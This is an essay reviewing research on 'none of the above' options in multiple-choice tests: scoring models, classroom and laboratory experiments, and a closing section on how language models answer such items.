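So a teacher with a strong class, or with a test that most people would otherwise pass easily, has a reason to use NOTA besides saving effort. The extra difficulty here comes from asking for more knowledge of the same subject, namely why each distractor is wrong, which is relevant to the complaint that NOTA makes items artificially harder. A teacher may not want to test that extra knowledge. For example, a chemistry teacher who only wants students to know the symbol for gold may not care whether they also know the symbol for silver.

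The argument depends on the assumptions behind the table. In *Number-Right, Item-Response, and Finite-State Scoring*, Rogers and Ndalichako (2000) identify two assumptions of finite-state scoring: that every option is equally easy to classify, and that students classify each option independently of the others. Both are questionable for NOTA items.

The assumption that all distractors are equally easy to reject matters because a student must reject all three to choose NOTA with certainty, and one tempting distractor can prevent that. If a student has a 70% chance of rejecting each distractor, they reject all three 34% of the time. If the chances are 90%, 90% and 30%, the average is still 70%, but they reject all three only 24% of the time. The independence assumption fails when a student can recall the answer, and this helps the student. Somebody who knows that the symbol for gold is Au can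 reject Ag, Fe and Cu at once, even without knowing what Cu stands for, because the item has only one correct answer, so *v* should be close to 1. The finite-state prediction therefore fits students who can only recognise the answer better than it fits those who can recall it, and most classes contain both.

### Students who are sure of something false

Misinformation normally lowers a student's score. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) compares six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice items, and shows that misinformed test-takers always have lower expected scores than completely ignorant ones. Frary describes a student who mistakes the correct answer for a distractor, crosses it out and guesses among the other options. That student is certain to be wrong, and under formula scoring would have scored higher by leaving the item blank.

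When "none of the above" is the correct answer, a student who holds a false belief loses the mark only if the false answer is on the list. If it isn't, the student picks "none of the above" and gets the mark. Gross raised this objection in 1994.

These undeserved marks can hide a real drop. For example, out of 100 students, 50 might know the answer, 40 might have no idea and 10 might be sure of something that isn't listed. On the ordinary form, the last two groups guess, so the expected number of correct answers is 50 plus a quarter of 50, or 62.5. If NOTA is the key, the 10 who don't find their answer choose it and are marked correct. If a fifth of the students who know the answer fail to choose NOTA, and those with no idea choose it a quarter of the time, the expected number is 40 + 10 + 10, or 60. The score barely changes, although 10 students who knew the answer lose the mark and 10 who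 were wrong gain it.

### When wrong answers cost marks

Scoring rules change the result because so much of the score on a NOTA item comes from guessing. Under ordinary formula scoring, a blind guess on a four-option item gains nothing on average. But a student who can rule out one option gains by guessing, and Frary stresses that the method isn't meant to discourage this. On 15 such items, a student who eliminates one distractor each time should get five right and ten wrong, a net gain of 1⅔ points. To stop a student from guessing between two remaining options, the penalty would have to be more than a full point per wrong answer.

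Under a penalty that harsh, a sensible student answers only when certain. For a student with *c* = 0.5, the chance of a correct answer on the ordinary form falls from 0.73 to 0.56. When NOTA is the key, it falls from 0.47 to 0.125, which is the chance of rejecting all three distractors. The gap between the two forms grows from 0.27 to 0.44. Penalties remove much of the luck that makes NOTA items look easier than they are, but they also leave very few correct answers for telling students apart.

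*A theoretical formalization of the probability of solving multiple-choice tests* compares penalties for wrong answers with rules that reward partial knowledge, assuming a rational test-taker who knows some fraction of the keys and distractors. A single penalty for wrong answers seems to work about as well as more elaborate schemes, or better, except in how well single items separate test-takers. Many real students are less rational. Frary notes that some leave items blank out of timidity, or because they wrongly believe that blind guessing will lower their score on average. A penalty could make these students look weak on NOTA items for reasons unrelated to the subject.

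### Why "all of the above" takes less knowledge

NOTA and AOTA look like mirror images, since one true option rules out NOTA and one false option rules out AOTA.

AOTA and NOTA differ in what a student must know to choose them with confidence. Two true options are enough for AOTA, as in the metals question, because an item has only one key. To choose NOTA, the student has to reject every other option. Finding two false options is almost no evidence for NOTA, because every ordinary item contains at least that many.

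If a question lists three options and a student has a chance *c* of classifying each one correctly, the probability of confirming at least two options when all three are true is 3*c*² − 2*c*³, and the probability of rejecting all three when they are false is *c*³. At *c* = 0.7, these probabilities are 78% for "all of the above" (AOTA) and 34% for "none of the above" (NOTA). With a fourth listed option, they become 92% and 24%, because the student has another chance to find a second true option in the first case and one more false option to reject in the second.

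This advantage only helps students who keep reading after they find a true option. When AOTA is the key, every other option is true, so a student who stops at the first one and picks it will get the question wrong. That may be why Jonsdottir and colleagues found the opposite of the expected result. Their students had an estimated 79% chance of answering correctly when AOTA was the key and 86% when NOTA was.

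## Experiments in classrooms and exams

To measure how NOTA affects scores, researchers must give comparable students the same questions with and without it. Wesman and Bennett did this in 1946 and found that NOTA items discriminated between strong and weak students less well than ordinary items. Rich and Johanson found the opposite in 1990, and most experimenters have found no difference. *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?* (Klapproth, 2025) lists conflicting results on difficulty as well, mostly for items on which NOTA is wrong. Separating items where NOTA is the right answer from those where it is wrong resolves much of the conflict over difficulty, but less of the conflict over discrimination.

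### When the right answer is missing

The most careful design comes from a first-year psychology course at McMaster University in Canada. As Pachai described it in a talk, the course had about 3,000 students a year, and each exam came in five versions containing the same five experimental questions. In every version, one question appeared in its ordinary form, one had NOTA as the key, and three had NOTA in place of a distractor. The questions swapped conditions from version to version, so each question appeared in all its forms. If weaker students happened to get one version, scores fell in every condition alike.

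One question asked which surrogate mother the infant monkeys in Harry Harlow's experiments became attached to. The correct answer was the one that gave the most contact comfort. The mother that most often delivered food drew 19% of the answers, and the one present at moments of danger drew only 4%.

Pachai, DiBattista and Kim (2015) report in *A Systematic Assessment of ‘None of the Above’ on Multiple Choice Tests* that questions became harder only when NOTA was the key. Discrimination didn't change, because the distractors lured strong and weak students equally. Strong students should be better at rejecting false options, but weak students score lower to begin with, so their scores have less room to fall. In the patchy-knowledge model from the previous section, when NOTA replaces the key, the score falls by 0.20 for a student who can classify 30% of options and by 0.26 for one who can classify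 70%.

DiBattista and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier with general-knowledge questions, and discrimination again stayed about the same. If the items had four options, the calculation in the previous section gives a *g* of about 0.05 and a *v* of about 0.80, meaning that guessers hardly ever chose NOTA and about a fifth of the students who knew the answer didn't choose it either. According to Klapproth's summary, DiBattista and colleagues think students who don't know the answer compare the listed options and take the one that seems closest to being right. Students who do this would rarely choose NOTA.

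Nona Tollefson ran several comparisons of this kind in the 1980s, and the earliest gave a different result from the rest. Tollefson and Tripp (1983), in *The Effect of Item Format on Item Difficulty and Item Discrimination*, randomly assigned 104 graduate students to three forms of a statistics test. The forms did not differ in difficulty, and the items with NOTA as the correct answer discriminated better than the others. But each form had only about 35 students, so the top and bottom 27% were nine people each, and one changed answer moves an item's *D* by 0.11.

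Tollefson and Chen (1986), in *A Comparison of Item Difficulty and Item Discrimination of Multiple-Choice Items*, then wrote parallel items on measurement concepts, statistical terms and synonyms. Items with NOTA as the key had the lowest median *p* in all three subjects and did not necessarily discriminate better. According to Atalmış and Kingston, Tollefson's 1987 article, again on statistics, found no significant change in difficulty when NOTA was a distractor and no change in discrimination, but found that NOTA caused problems as the key. The 1983 result on discrimination looks like a chance finding from small numbers.

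Atalmış and Kingston ran their own experiment on 585 American pupils in the seventh and eighth grades. They wrote nine sets of three algebra questions. The questions in each set differed only in their numbers and their format: four ordinary options, three ordinary options, or three ordinary options and NOTA. In one question, pupils had to choose the expression for "3 times 5 more than *x*". The correct answer is 3(*x* + 5), but pupils who multiply *x* by 3 before adding 5 would choose 3*x* + 5.

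NOTA was the key in only three of the nine sets, and the results for those three differed widely. In one, *p* fell from 0.67 to 0.43 and the item's correlation with the total score rose from 0.35 to 0.50. In the other two, *p* fell by just 0.01, but in one of these the correlation dropped from 0.38 to 0.08. For *p* to stay almost the same while the correlation fell that far, weak pupils must have gained about as many marks as strong pupils lost. Atalmış and Kingston say this supports the complaint that NOTA as key gives pupils undeserved marks. It is a clear example of what Gross described, though one item out of three is weak evidence.

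### When the right answer is still listed

The patchy-knowledge model predicts a small loss here, but most experimenters have found no significant loss. Atalmış and Kingston's six sets with NOTA as a distractor had a mean *p* of 0.44, against 0.47 for the ordinary versions. That difference is not significant either, but their test was weak because it treated each item as a single observation, which made the sample size six rather than 585.

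The McMaster result is stronger evidence. If the five versions were distributed evenly, about 600 students answered each form of a question, and Pachai and colleagues still found no effect on difficulty, whichever distractor NOTA replaced.

They did find an effect on discrimination. It fell when NOTA replaced the distractors that best separated strong students from weak ones, but did not change when NOTA replaced the poorest distractor. In the earlier talk, Pachai had sorted the distractors by popularity instead and saw no effect on discrimination. The two methods can easily rank distractors differently, because one that attracts 19% of the class may attract strong and weak students alike. Experimenters who chose which distractor to replace by its popularity, as Tollefson and Crehan and colleagues did, were therefore not controlling for how well it separated strong students from weak ones,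 which mattered most to discrimination.

A teacher can replace a bad distractor with NOTA without harm, but NOTA is worse than a good distractor. Pachai and colleagues conclude more strictly that test writers should avoid it.

Whether NOTA seems to make an item harder also depends on whether the experimenter added it as an extra option or substituted it for an existing one. Atalmış and Kingston's design allows both comparisons on the same content. Compared with the four-option questions, the NOTA versions had NOTA in place of a distractor, and their *p* was 0.03 lower. Compared with the three-option questions, which had a mean *p* of 0.52, they had NOTA as an extra option, and their *p* was 0.08 lower.

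Guessing accounts for most of the second difference. Under the know-or-guess model, a *p* of 0.52 with three options means that 28% of pupils knew the answer. Give the other 72% a fourth option to guess at, and *p* should fall to 0.46. The NOTA items came out at 0.44 and the ordinary four-option items at 0.47, so NOTA did roughly the work of any other fourth option. (The three-option questions also came last in the test, after pupils had practised on two similar ones, which probably made them look a little easier than they were.)

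| Experiment | Difficulty with NOTA as key | Difficulty with NOTA as distractor | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tollefson and Tripp | No change | No change | Better with NOTA as key |
| Tollefson and Chen | Harder | Easier than with NOTA as key | Not necessarily better with NOTA as key |
| DiBattista and colleagues | Harder, 0.61 to 0.42 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Pachai and colleagues | Harder | No change | Worse if NOTA replaced a good distractor |
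| Atalmış and Kingston | 0.46 to 0.37, three items, not tested | 0.47 to 0.44, not significant | No significant change overall |

Averaging over both roles hides this pattern. Hammad (2021), in *The effect of using "none of the above" option on psychometric properties*, gave 240 people two forms of a 25-item test. In the second form, NOTA replaced the key in 13 items and a distractor in the other 12. Hammad concludes that NOTA made the test harder but did not change its discrimination or reliability. If the experiments in the table are a guide, the 13 items where NOTA replaced the key probably caused most of the added difficulty, but a single comparison for the whole test can't confirm this.

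### Two experiments that do not fit

Klapproth's own experiment contradicts the pattern. In it, 128 students at German-language universities, three quarters of them in psychology, answered 30 four-option questions on politics and history. They followed a link on Instagram or WhatsApp and took the test online, unsupervised and unpaid. The mean *p* was 0.75 in the group that never saw NOTA, 0.44 in the group with NOTA mainly as a distractor, and 0.49 in the group with NOTA mainly as the key. The last two groups did not differ significantly, and Klapproth concludes that the role of NOTA didn't matter.

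Each version used NOTA only "mainly" in one role, which undermines that conclusion. To keep students from noticing a pattern, Klapproth reversed the role of NOTA on ten of the 30 items. The "distractor" version therefore had 20 items with NOTA as distractor and ten with NOTA as key, and the "key" version had the opposite, so each version's mean covers items of both kinds.

One can try to unmix them. Compared with the ordinary test, students lost 9.28 marks on the first version and 7.78 on the second. Suppose that the groups knew equally much and that every item reacted to NOTA in the same way. Then

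$$20d + 10k = 9.28 \qquad 10d + 20k = 7.78$$

where *d* and *k* are here the marks lost per item with NOTA as distractor and as key. The solution is *d* = 0.36 and *k* = 0.21. That would mean NOTA did far more damage when the right answer was still on the list, the reverse of what other experimenters found. It is more likely that the "distractor" group simply knew less about politics. Klapproth did not measure prior knowledge, and mentions it as a possible source of error. A few unchanged questions given to all three groups would have settled it.

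A weaker group can explain why scores on one NOTA version were lower than on the other, but probably not why both were so low. With an ordinary score of 0.75, the patchy-knowledge model predicts 0.62 for the "distractor" version and 0.55 for the "key" version. Students scored lower on both. In Klapproth's analysis of wrong answers for the "distractor" version, NOTA drew 33.6% of the choices and the right answer drew 37.5%, so these students readily chose NOTA. They may have doubted right answers that they would have accepted on an ordinary test.

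Some of the questions could cause a different problem. One asks for the official names of the two German states after the Second World War, and lists "East and West Germany" as a distractor. When NOTA replaces the official names, a student who knows them could still choose "East and West Germany". A strict marker can defend NOTA as the correct answer there, as with the embryo and the fetus.

The Icelandic experiment by Jonsdottir and colleagues goes against the table in the other direction. Their 271 statistics students worked in an online drill system called tutor-web, which also supplied their exams during the pandemic. For the comparison of NOTA and AOTA they gave about 51,000 answers to four-option items, or roughly 190 each. After adjusting for the student and the type of question, the researchers estimated these chances of a correct answer:

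| Fourth option | As distractor | As key |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| All of the above | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary option (no NOTA or AOTA on the item) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

NOTA lowered these students' scores more as a distractor than as the key. The patchy-knowledge model with *c* = 0.7 reproduces two of the figures exactly, 0.89 for ordinary items and 0.82 for items with NOTA as a distractor. But it predicts 0.63 for items with NOTA as the key, on which the students scored 0.86.

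The way the system built its questions probably explains the gap. The researchers wrote 15 question stems, each with a pool of true statements and a pool of false ones. The software drew options from these pools at random to make about 300 items per stem. A student who worked through 190 items saw the same false statements repeatedly, usually with an explanation afterwards. By the end, many students could probably reject a list of three false statements on sight. In the know-or-guess model, an ordinary score of 0.89 means that 85% of students knew the answer. *v* must then have been at least 0.84, however the guessers behaved, and about 0.97 if they chose NOTA at the chance rate. *v* was lower for the students in DiBattista and colleagues' study, who had presumably never studied the distractors in the general-knowledge questions they answered.

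So removing the right answer lowers people's scores less when they have practised on the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

### How often NOTA is right

Results also depend on how often NOTA is the key across the test, because students can notice and adjust. A common recommendation, from a textbook by Mehrens and Lehmann, is to make NOTA correct on one in *c* of the items that include it, where *c* is the number of options. The McMaster exams followed this rule in their experimental questions, with NOTA as the key to one of the four NOTA items in each version. On tutor-web, 26% of the answers given to NOTA items were for items where NOTA was correct.

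In Klapproth's "key" version, NOTA appeared on all 30 items and was the correct answer on 20. A student who chose NOTA every time would have scored 20, well above the group's average of 14.73. On the "distractor" version, the same strategy would have scored 10, below the average of 13.23. In Hammad's form, NOTA was correct on just over half the items. In designs like these, part of any difference between results with NOTA as the correct answer and results with NOTA as a distractor comes from how many marks students gain by favoring NOTA.

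Experiments that give the same students both versions of a test have a different weakness, because students may do better the second time through practice alone. Nejati and Morady (2015), in *Effectiveness of Options in Multiple-choice Items*, gave 142 Iranian high-school students a reading test in English, and two weeks later gave them the same passages and questions with NOTA in eight of the 32 items. Most of the eight became easier, and the mean difficulty fell from 1.54 to 0.91 on a scale where higher means harder. This is a rare experiment in which NOTA seems to help, but practice is at least as good an explanation, because no second group took the ordinary test twice.

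### Discrimination and reliability

Sorting by role does not reconcile Rich and Johanson's finding with the others. Nejati and Morady, who summarise it in more detail than most reviewers, report that with NOTA, difficulty moved towards the optimal level, discrimination tended to rise, and reliability stayed the same. The change in difficulty may explain the rise in discrimination. Almost everybody gets an easy item right, so making it harder can help it separate people, whereas making an already hard item harder can only worsen it.

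The other experiments are compatible with that idea. Atalmış and Kingston's ordinary questions had a mean *p* of 0.46, already below the recommended level of about 0.62, and NOTA lowered it to 0.41. The average correlation between an item and the total score fell from 0.45 to 0.42. Klapproth's ordinary questions, at 0.75, were easier than recommended, but the NOTA versions were much harder than recommended, and the average correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and 0.38. None of these changes was significant, but all were decreases, and they suggest that a teacher should check how hard a test already is before adding NOTA.

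NOTA may reduce reliability more than "no significant difference" suggests. Atalmış and Kingston found a coefficient of 0.65 for nine ordinary four-option items and 0.58 for nine NOTA items. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, the nine NOTA items measured about as consistently as seven ordinary ones. Klapproth used McDonald's omega, which is read in much the same way as KR-20, and got 0.90 without NOTA, 0.88 with NOTA mainly as a distractor and 0.87 with NOTA mainly as the key. The drop from 0.90 to 0.87 is like that from shortening a 30-item test to about 20 items.

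Neither experiment was large enough to tell such a loss from chance. Klapproth had calculated that the study needed 153 participants to detect a medium-sized effect but recruited 128, and concedes that comparing correlations takes even larger samples. The evidence is consistent both with a NOTA option that does no harm to reliability and with one that wastes a quarter of the test.

### All of the above as key and as distractor

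Experiments on students find that items are harder when AOTA is the correct answer, although item-writing guides warn that it gives the answer away to students with partial knowledge. In the tutor-web data, these items were the hardest format, and students answered them correctly ten percentage points less often than ordinary items. In *The Impact of the “all-of-the-above” Option and Student Ability*, Huang, Trevisan and Storfer (2007) put ten experimental items into three forms of a test and gave the forms at random to university students. Items were harder for students at every level of ability when AOTA was correct, though high-ability students still scored significantly better than the others.

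Stopping at the first true option, a habit that works on ordinary items, would be enough to produce this result. Suppose a student with *c* = 0.7 faces three true options and AOTA. The student has a 78% chance of recognising at least two options as true, which implies that AOTA is correct, and a 19% chance of recognising exactly one. If students who recognise only one split evenly between that option and AOTA, the expected score is 0.89, no lower than on an ordinary item. If they always choose the option they recognise, the expected score is 0.79, which is what Jonsdottir and colleagues observed. The model is crude, so the match to two decimals is partly luck, but it shows that the students need not have lacked any knowledge of statistics.

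The drill's instructions may have encouraged the habit. The stem the researchers quote ends with an instruction to check "the most appropriate answer", and AOTA always came last, after three true statements.

As a distractor, AOTA made almost no difference (0.88 against 0.89), probably because each item had two false statements and spotting either one was enough to rule out AOTA. AOTA therefore lowers scores only when it is the key, which matches what most experimenters found for NOTA. But students who miss an AOTA key have accepted a true statement too early, while those who miss a NOTA key have accepted a false one.

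### How students reached their choice

Almost all of these experimenters collected only scores, which don't show how students reached their answers. But in one test of quantitative problem-solving, 169 university students answered 30 multiple-choice problems and wrote down their reasoning on those with a NOTA option. Students who failed to solve a problem were more attracted to NOTA than to the specific wrong answers. The attraction was strongest among those whose reasoning, though faulty, was best. Students who had carefully worked out a wrong answer and then couldn't find it on the list felt confident enough to conclude that nothing listed was right.

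This guesser is very different from the one in DiBattista and colleagues' experiment, who picks the option that looks closest and almost never chooses NOTA. The difference probably comes from the subject being tested. A calculation gives the student a number to look for, while a half-remembered fact only makes one option sound better than the others. If so, *g* should be high in mathematics and low in general knowledge, and a single figure for students' willingness to choose NOTA would be wrong for both.

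The written solutions also bear on Gross's worry about rewarding a student with a serious misconception. In these problems, NOTA as the key would mostly reward students who had nearly solved the problem and slipped somewhere, which is less unfair. The outcome is worse for these students when NOTA is a distractor, because they choose it confidently and get nothing, while a classmate who has no idea how to begin and guesses at random is right a quarter of the time.

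Some researchers suspect that test-takers favour NOTA whatever the question. *A novel examination of none-of-the-above as it influences examinee item responses*, a 2023 doctoral dissertation at James Madison University in Virginia, tested this directly, on the grounds that earlier researchers had assumed the tendency without checking for it. It compared people who took a test with NOTA to people who took one without it, adjusting for ability, which Klapproth's comparison did not do. The results were mixed on both difficulty and the supposed tendency, as would be expected if NOTA's appeal depends on the question and on what the person has already worked out.

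Random assignment can show how much removing the right answer lowered the score, but not why students lost the mark. They may have forgotten the answer, never looked past a tempting distractor, or distrusted NOTA. The marks students kept are just as ambiguous, because a student who has the right answer in mind and a student who has a wrong answer in mind that isn't listed both choose NOTA.

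## Laboratory studies of how people decide that no option is right

Psychologists who study memory have found ways to distinguish people's reasons for choosing NOTA or passing over it. In a laboratory, they can control what participants learn before a test and then ask how sure participants are of each choice.

### Ways of arriving at NOTA

If Au is missing from the options in the gold question, one person may recall Au and see that it isn't listed. Another may be unable to recall Au but reject Ag, Fe and Cu by remembering what they stand for, which memory researchers call recall-to-reject. Someone who recalls nothing useful can still choose NOTA because none of the options seems familiar.

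Jang, Pashler and Huber (2014), in *Manipulations of Choice Familiarity in Multiple-Choice Testing Support a Retrieval Practice Account*, separated these routes with four vocabulary experiments. In each, 41 American students studied 96 Swahili words with their English translations, took a four-option test on most of the words, and then were asked to translate all of them without options. For example, a student might learn that *wingu* means cloud and *mashua* means boat. A question where NOTA was the correct answer could then ask for the meaning of *wingu* and offer "boat", two English words that weren't on the study list, and NOTA.

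The experiments differed in how many of the wrong options came from the study list:

| Wrong options | Ordinary | NOTA as distractor | NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None studied (Experiment 1) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| One studied when NOTA was the key (Experiment 2) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The same, repeated (Experiment 4) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| All studied (Experiment 3) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

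In Experiment 1, participants chose NOTA correctly 85% of the time, but they could translate only 33% of the words left out of the multiple-choice test, so they can't have made most of those correct choices by recalling the answer. They must often have noticed that none of the options had been on the study list. Adding one studied word to the options lowered the rate of correct NOTA choices by about ten percentage points, and in Experiment 2 participants chose the studied word 20% of the time when NOTA was correct.

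These students also scored five to eight points lower when NOTA was a distractor, whereas most classroom experimenters found no significant loss. NOTA was correct on half of the questions that offered it, which gave participants more reason to choose it than students have in most exams.

Jang and colleagues used the final translation test to see how participants had dealt with the studied word. Participants who had accepted "boat" as the meaning of *wingu* should have translated worse afterwards, while those who had rejected "boat" by recalling *mashua* would have practised that pair and should have translated better. They translated better, recalling 36% of the words from questions with NOTA as the key in Experiment 2, against 28% of the words left out of the multiple-choice test. In Experiment 4 the figures were 39% and 32%.

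There was no reliable gain when none of the wrong options was familiar, or when all of them were. Rejecting three studied words by recall takes three separate efforts, and Jang and colleagues suggest that participants may have avoided this work. Some may have done it, since Experiment 3, where all the wrong options were familiar, showed a gain of four points, though not a reliable one. But this experiment is the closest to a real exam, where every wrong option comes from the course, and it provides little evidence that people check each option against memory.

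In Experiment 4, participants also labelled each choice a pure guess, an educated guess or something they certainly remembered. They were told to use the last label only if they had recalled the translation, and to call an answer reached by elimination an educated guess. Educated guesses made up about 29% of the correct answers when NOTA was the key, compared with 24% on ordinary questions and 21% when NOTA was a distractor. Recall-to-reject predicts this rise, but pure guesses became more common too, so I put more weight on the translation scores.

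Participants labeled about 62% of their correct NOTA choices "certainly remember". For a third of those, they gave a wrong translation in the final test shortly afterwards. Some probably chose NOTA because the wrong word they had in mind wasn't listed, and so earned the undeserved mark that Gross complained about. But ordinary forgetting may explain many of these errors, because the share was about the same on questions that had listed the right word.

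### Missing NOTA despite being able to recall the answer

Odegard and Koen (2007) had people read nonfiction passages, answer multiple-choice questions about them, and later answer questions with no options. The practice helped later recall only if the right answer had been among the options. According to Little, people avoided NOTA when it was correct, chose a false option, and were then likely to give a wrong answer later. Odegard and Koen compared five-option questions containing NOTA with four-option questions without it, so a lower chance of guessing right accounts for part of the difference on the practice test.

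A person who passes over "none of the above" (NOTA) when it is correct may not know the answer. To account for this, Blendermann, Little and Gray (2020) asked trivia questions in three formats: with no options, with NOTA as the correct answer, and with NOTA as a wrong option. They rotated the questions so that each appeared in every format. According to Little's summary, people answered more questions correctly with no options than when NOTA was the correct answer.

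This result helps to constrain *v*, the chance that someone who knows the answer chooses NOTA when it is the key. If everyone who could recall the answer had chosen NOTA, the NOTA score would have been at least as high as the recall score, and lucky guesses would have raised it further. It was lower, so *v* was below 1 even for people who could produce the answer unaided. Patchy knowledge can't fully explain this, because a student who recognises Au only when it is listed would also have failed the question with no options.

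Little's explanation is that people avoid NOTA. But wrong options can also change what comes to mind. A person asked for the capital of Australia with no options listed may say Canberra, but if Sydney is listed, the same person may settle on it before thinking of Canberra. Jang and colleagues raise another possibility, that people recall the right answer, don't see it among the options and start to doubt it. The comparison of scores fits all three explanations.

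In *Using the regulation of accuracy to study performance*, Luna and Martín-Luengo (2017) showed 68 students in Turkey a three-minute film of a bank robbery and asked 28 questions, each with five options and no NOTA. Half of the questions lacked the right answer, and the students knew that this could happen. One question asked what kind of gloves the robber wore. The answer was latex, which one version of the question replaced with cotton. Students had to pick an option for every question, but they could also write in an answer if they were certain of it and didn't see it listed.

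They wrote in an answer on 16% of the questions that lacked the right answer, and on 4% of those that included it. When the right answer was listed, they chose it 51% of the time. After correction for guessing, this implies that about 39% knew it. Far fewer people were therefore willing to write in an answer that wasn't listed than could pick it from a list. Some of those who could pick it could probably only recognise it, and others may have recalled it without being certain.

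### How sure people are when the answer is missing

Students in the robbery experiment were less confident in their choices when the right answer was missing, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. This is a large average difference, but students still made confident mistakes. Luna and Martín-Luengo counted 361 answers that students rated as 100% likely to be right and preferred to report as their single choice. Of these, 28% were for questions with no right option. Excluding questions where they wrote something in, students chose a wrong option with full confidence on about one in eight of the questions that lacked the right answer.

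Little's four experiments tested the opposite case, in which the right answer is still listed and NOTA replaces a distractor. Two used trivia questions, with 41 students and 50 online workers after exclusions. The other two used review questions in Little's cognitive psychology course, with 41 students each. Participants rated their confidence from 10 to 50 after every question and gave each format an overall rating at the end.

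| Experiment | Accuracy, NOTA / ordinary | Confidence per question, NOTA / ordinary | Overall confidence, NOTA / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, students, trivia | 53% / 56% | 27.9 / 27.8 | 26.5 / 31.7 |
| 1b, online workers, trivia | 64% / 68% | 32.0 / 33.0 | 28.7 / 33.6 |
| 2a, course questions | 68% / 68% | 34.9 / 34.3 | 26.7 / 36.6 |
| 2b, course questions | 66% / 66% | 33.3 / 33.2 | 26.9 / 33.4 |

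None of the differences in accuracy or in confidence per question was significant, but a small loss of accuracy is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for the two trivia experiments together runs from a loss of eight points to a gain of one. The patchy-knowledge model predicts a loss of three to five points for four-option items of similar difficulty. Little also replaced whichever option came last, so the replaced option was sometimes a tempting distractor and sometimes a weak one.

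Participants' overall ratings were lower for NOTA in all four experiments. They wrote that NOTA made them second-guess themselves or suspect a trick, although their ratings of individual answers a few minutes earlier showed no such effect. Little suggests that people judge a single answer by what they know about the question, but a format by their general beliefs about it. Students' complaints about NOTA are therefore poor evidence of how it affects them during a test, at least when it is a distractor.

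Each course experiment also included one question whose correct answer was NOTA and whose wrong options were unusually tempting. Only 22% of students got it right in the first experiment and 7% in the second, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Their average confidence was 37.8 and 31.2, close to their confidence on the other NOTA questions, which about two thirds of students answered correctly. This is only a single question, but it suggests that leaving out the right answer lowers confidence only when the remaining options are unconvincing.

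### Accepting or rejecting one option at a time

On an ordinary test, people can compare the options and take the best one without deciding whether it is true. Discrete-option testing prevents this by showing the options one at a time in random order and requiring the test-taker to accept or reject each before seeing the next. In the usual version, test-takers earn the mark by accepting the key and lose it by accepting a distractor or rejecting the key. *An Experimental Validation of Sequential Multiple-Choice Tests* (2021) found that this format made guessing the right answer much harder, while the scores were as valid and reliable as those from a conventional test.

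In this format, scores depend on how convinced a person has to be before accepting an option. The psychologist Martin Papenberg found that people who are more reluctant to accept an option score higher on such tests. People who accept too readily often choose a plausible wrong answer before the correct one appears.

A small model shows how much this threshold can matter for NOTA. Suppose each option produces some degree of conviction that it is right, averaging 0 for distractors and 2 for the key, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. When the options are shown one at a time, the person accepts the first one whose conviction exceeds the threshold. When all the options are shown together, including NOTA, the person chooses the most convincing one if it exceeds the threshold and NOTA otherwise. On an ordinary four-option item without NOTA, the person chooses the most convincing option regardless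 of the threshold and is right 82% of the time.

| Threshold | One at a time | NOTA as distractor | NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

The person's knowledge is the same in every row, but when NOTA is the correct answer, the score ranges from 33% to 93% depending only on how readily the person accepts an option. As the person becomes more reluctant to accept options, the one-at-a-time score rises and then falls, so Papenberg's finding suggests that most people start out accepting options too readily.

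A threshold between 0.5 and 1 also reproduces the usual classroom result, in which scores fall sharply only when NOTA is the key. Patchy knowledge would produce a similar pattern, so we can't tell from those scores alone whether students lacked knowledge or accepted weak options. Changing the threshold can distinguish these explanations. If people become stricter without learning more, their scores should rise when NOTA is the key and fall when it is a distractor, whereas learning more about the subject should raise both scores.

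### Taking the same measures from a language model

A researcher can easily measure free recall in a model by giving it the stem without options and marking its answer. The stem must make sense alone, which "Which of these is a metal?" does not. Blendermann and colleagues had to compare different people on the same question, because someone who has just answered it will remember it. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no such memory, so a researcher can ask the same model both ways and find the individual questions on which it produces the right answer but fails to choose NOTA.

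A researcher can measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a number or by reading the probability it assigns to each option's letter. Those probabilities are relative to the other listed options, so a high value for B may mean only that A and C are worse. Asking a model in general terms whether NOTA makes it less sure would be even less useful, because it could repeat what people have written about such questions, much as Little's participants relied on their beliefs about the format.

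To collect one-at-a-time judgements from a language model, the researcher can show it the stem with a single option, ask whether that option is correct, and start a new conversation for the next option, so that no judgement affects another. If the probability of "yes" is available, the researcher can also apply a strict or a lenient threshold to the same replies. With people, changing the threshold would require new instructions and another test.

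Familiarity is harder to control. Jang and colleagues taught their participants the words, so they knew which ones had been studied, but a researcher usually can't tell how often "Ag" appeared near "gold" in a model's training data. Teaching the model an invented vocabulary in the prompt would restore that control, but the model could then look the words up there, which Jang's participants could not do.

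## Experiments that replace a language model's right answer with none of the above

Like students, language models lose by far the most marks to "none of the above" (NOTA) when it is the right answer. How many they lose depends on the model and the subject, and possibly on which questions the researchers included.

### The first experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied the calibration of models built at the AI company Anthropic, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model is well calibrated if the answers it considers 70% likely are right 70% of the time. The largest model was well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but it could do this by comparing the options with one another. To test whether it could judge each option by itself, the researchers replaced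 the last option of each question with NOTA.

In one example, the question is who was the first president of the United States, and the options are Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson. NOTA replaces the last option, Michael Jackson, so Washington is still right. NOTA becomes the right answer only when the original right answer came last, which should happen on about a quarter of four-option questions. On MMLU, accuracy fell steeply, and the largest model was strongly biased against NOTA. Including five solved examples in the prompt did not remove the bias, and including 20 worked no better.

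Yet the same model was well calibrated when the researchers showed it a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true. This suggests that the model's difficulty was at least partly with the NOTA option itself. The accuracy figures don't separate questions where NOTA was the correct answer from the rest, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from those questions.

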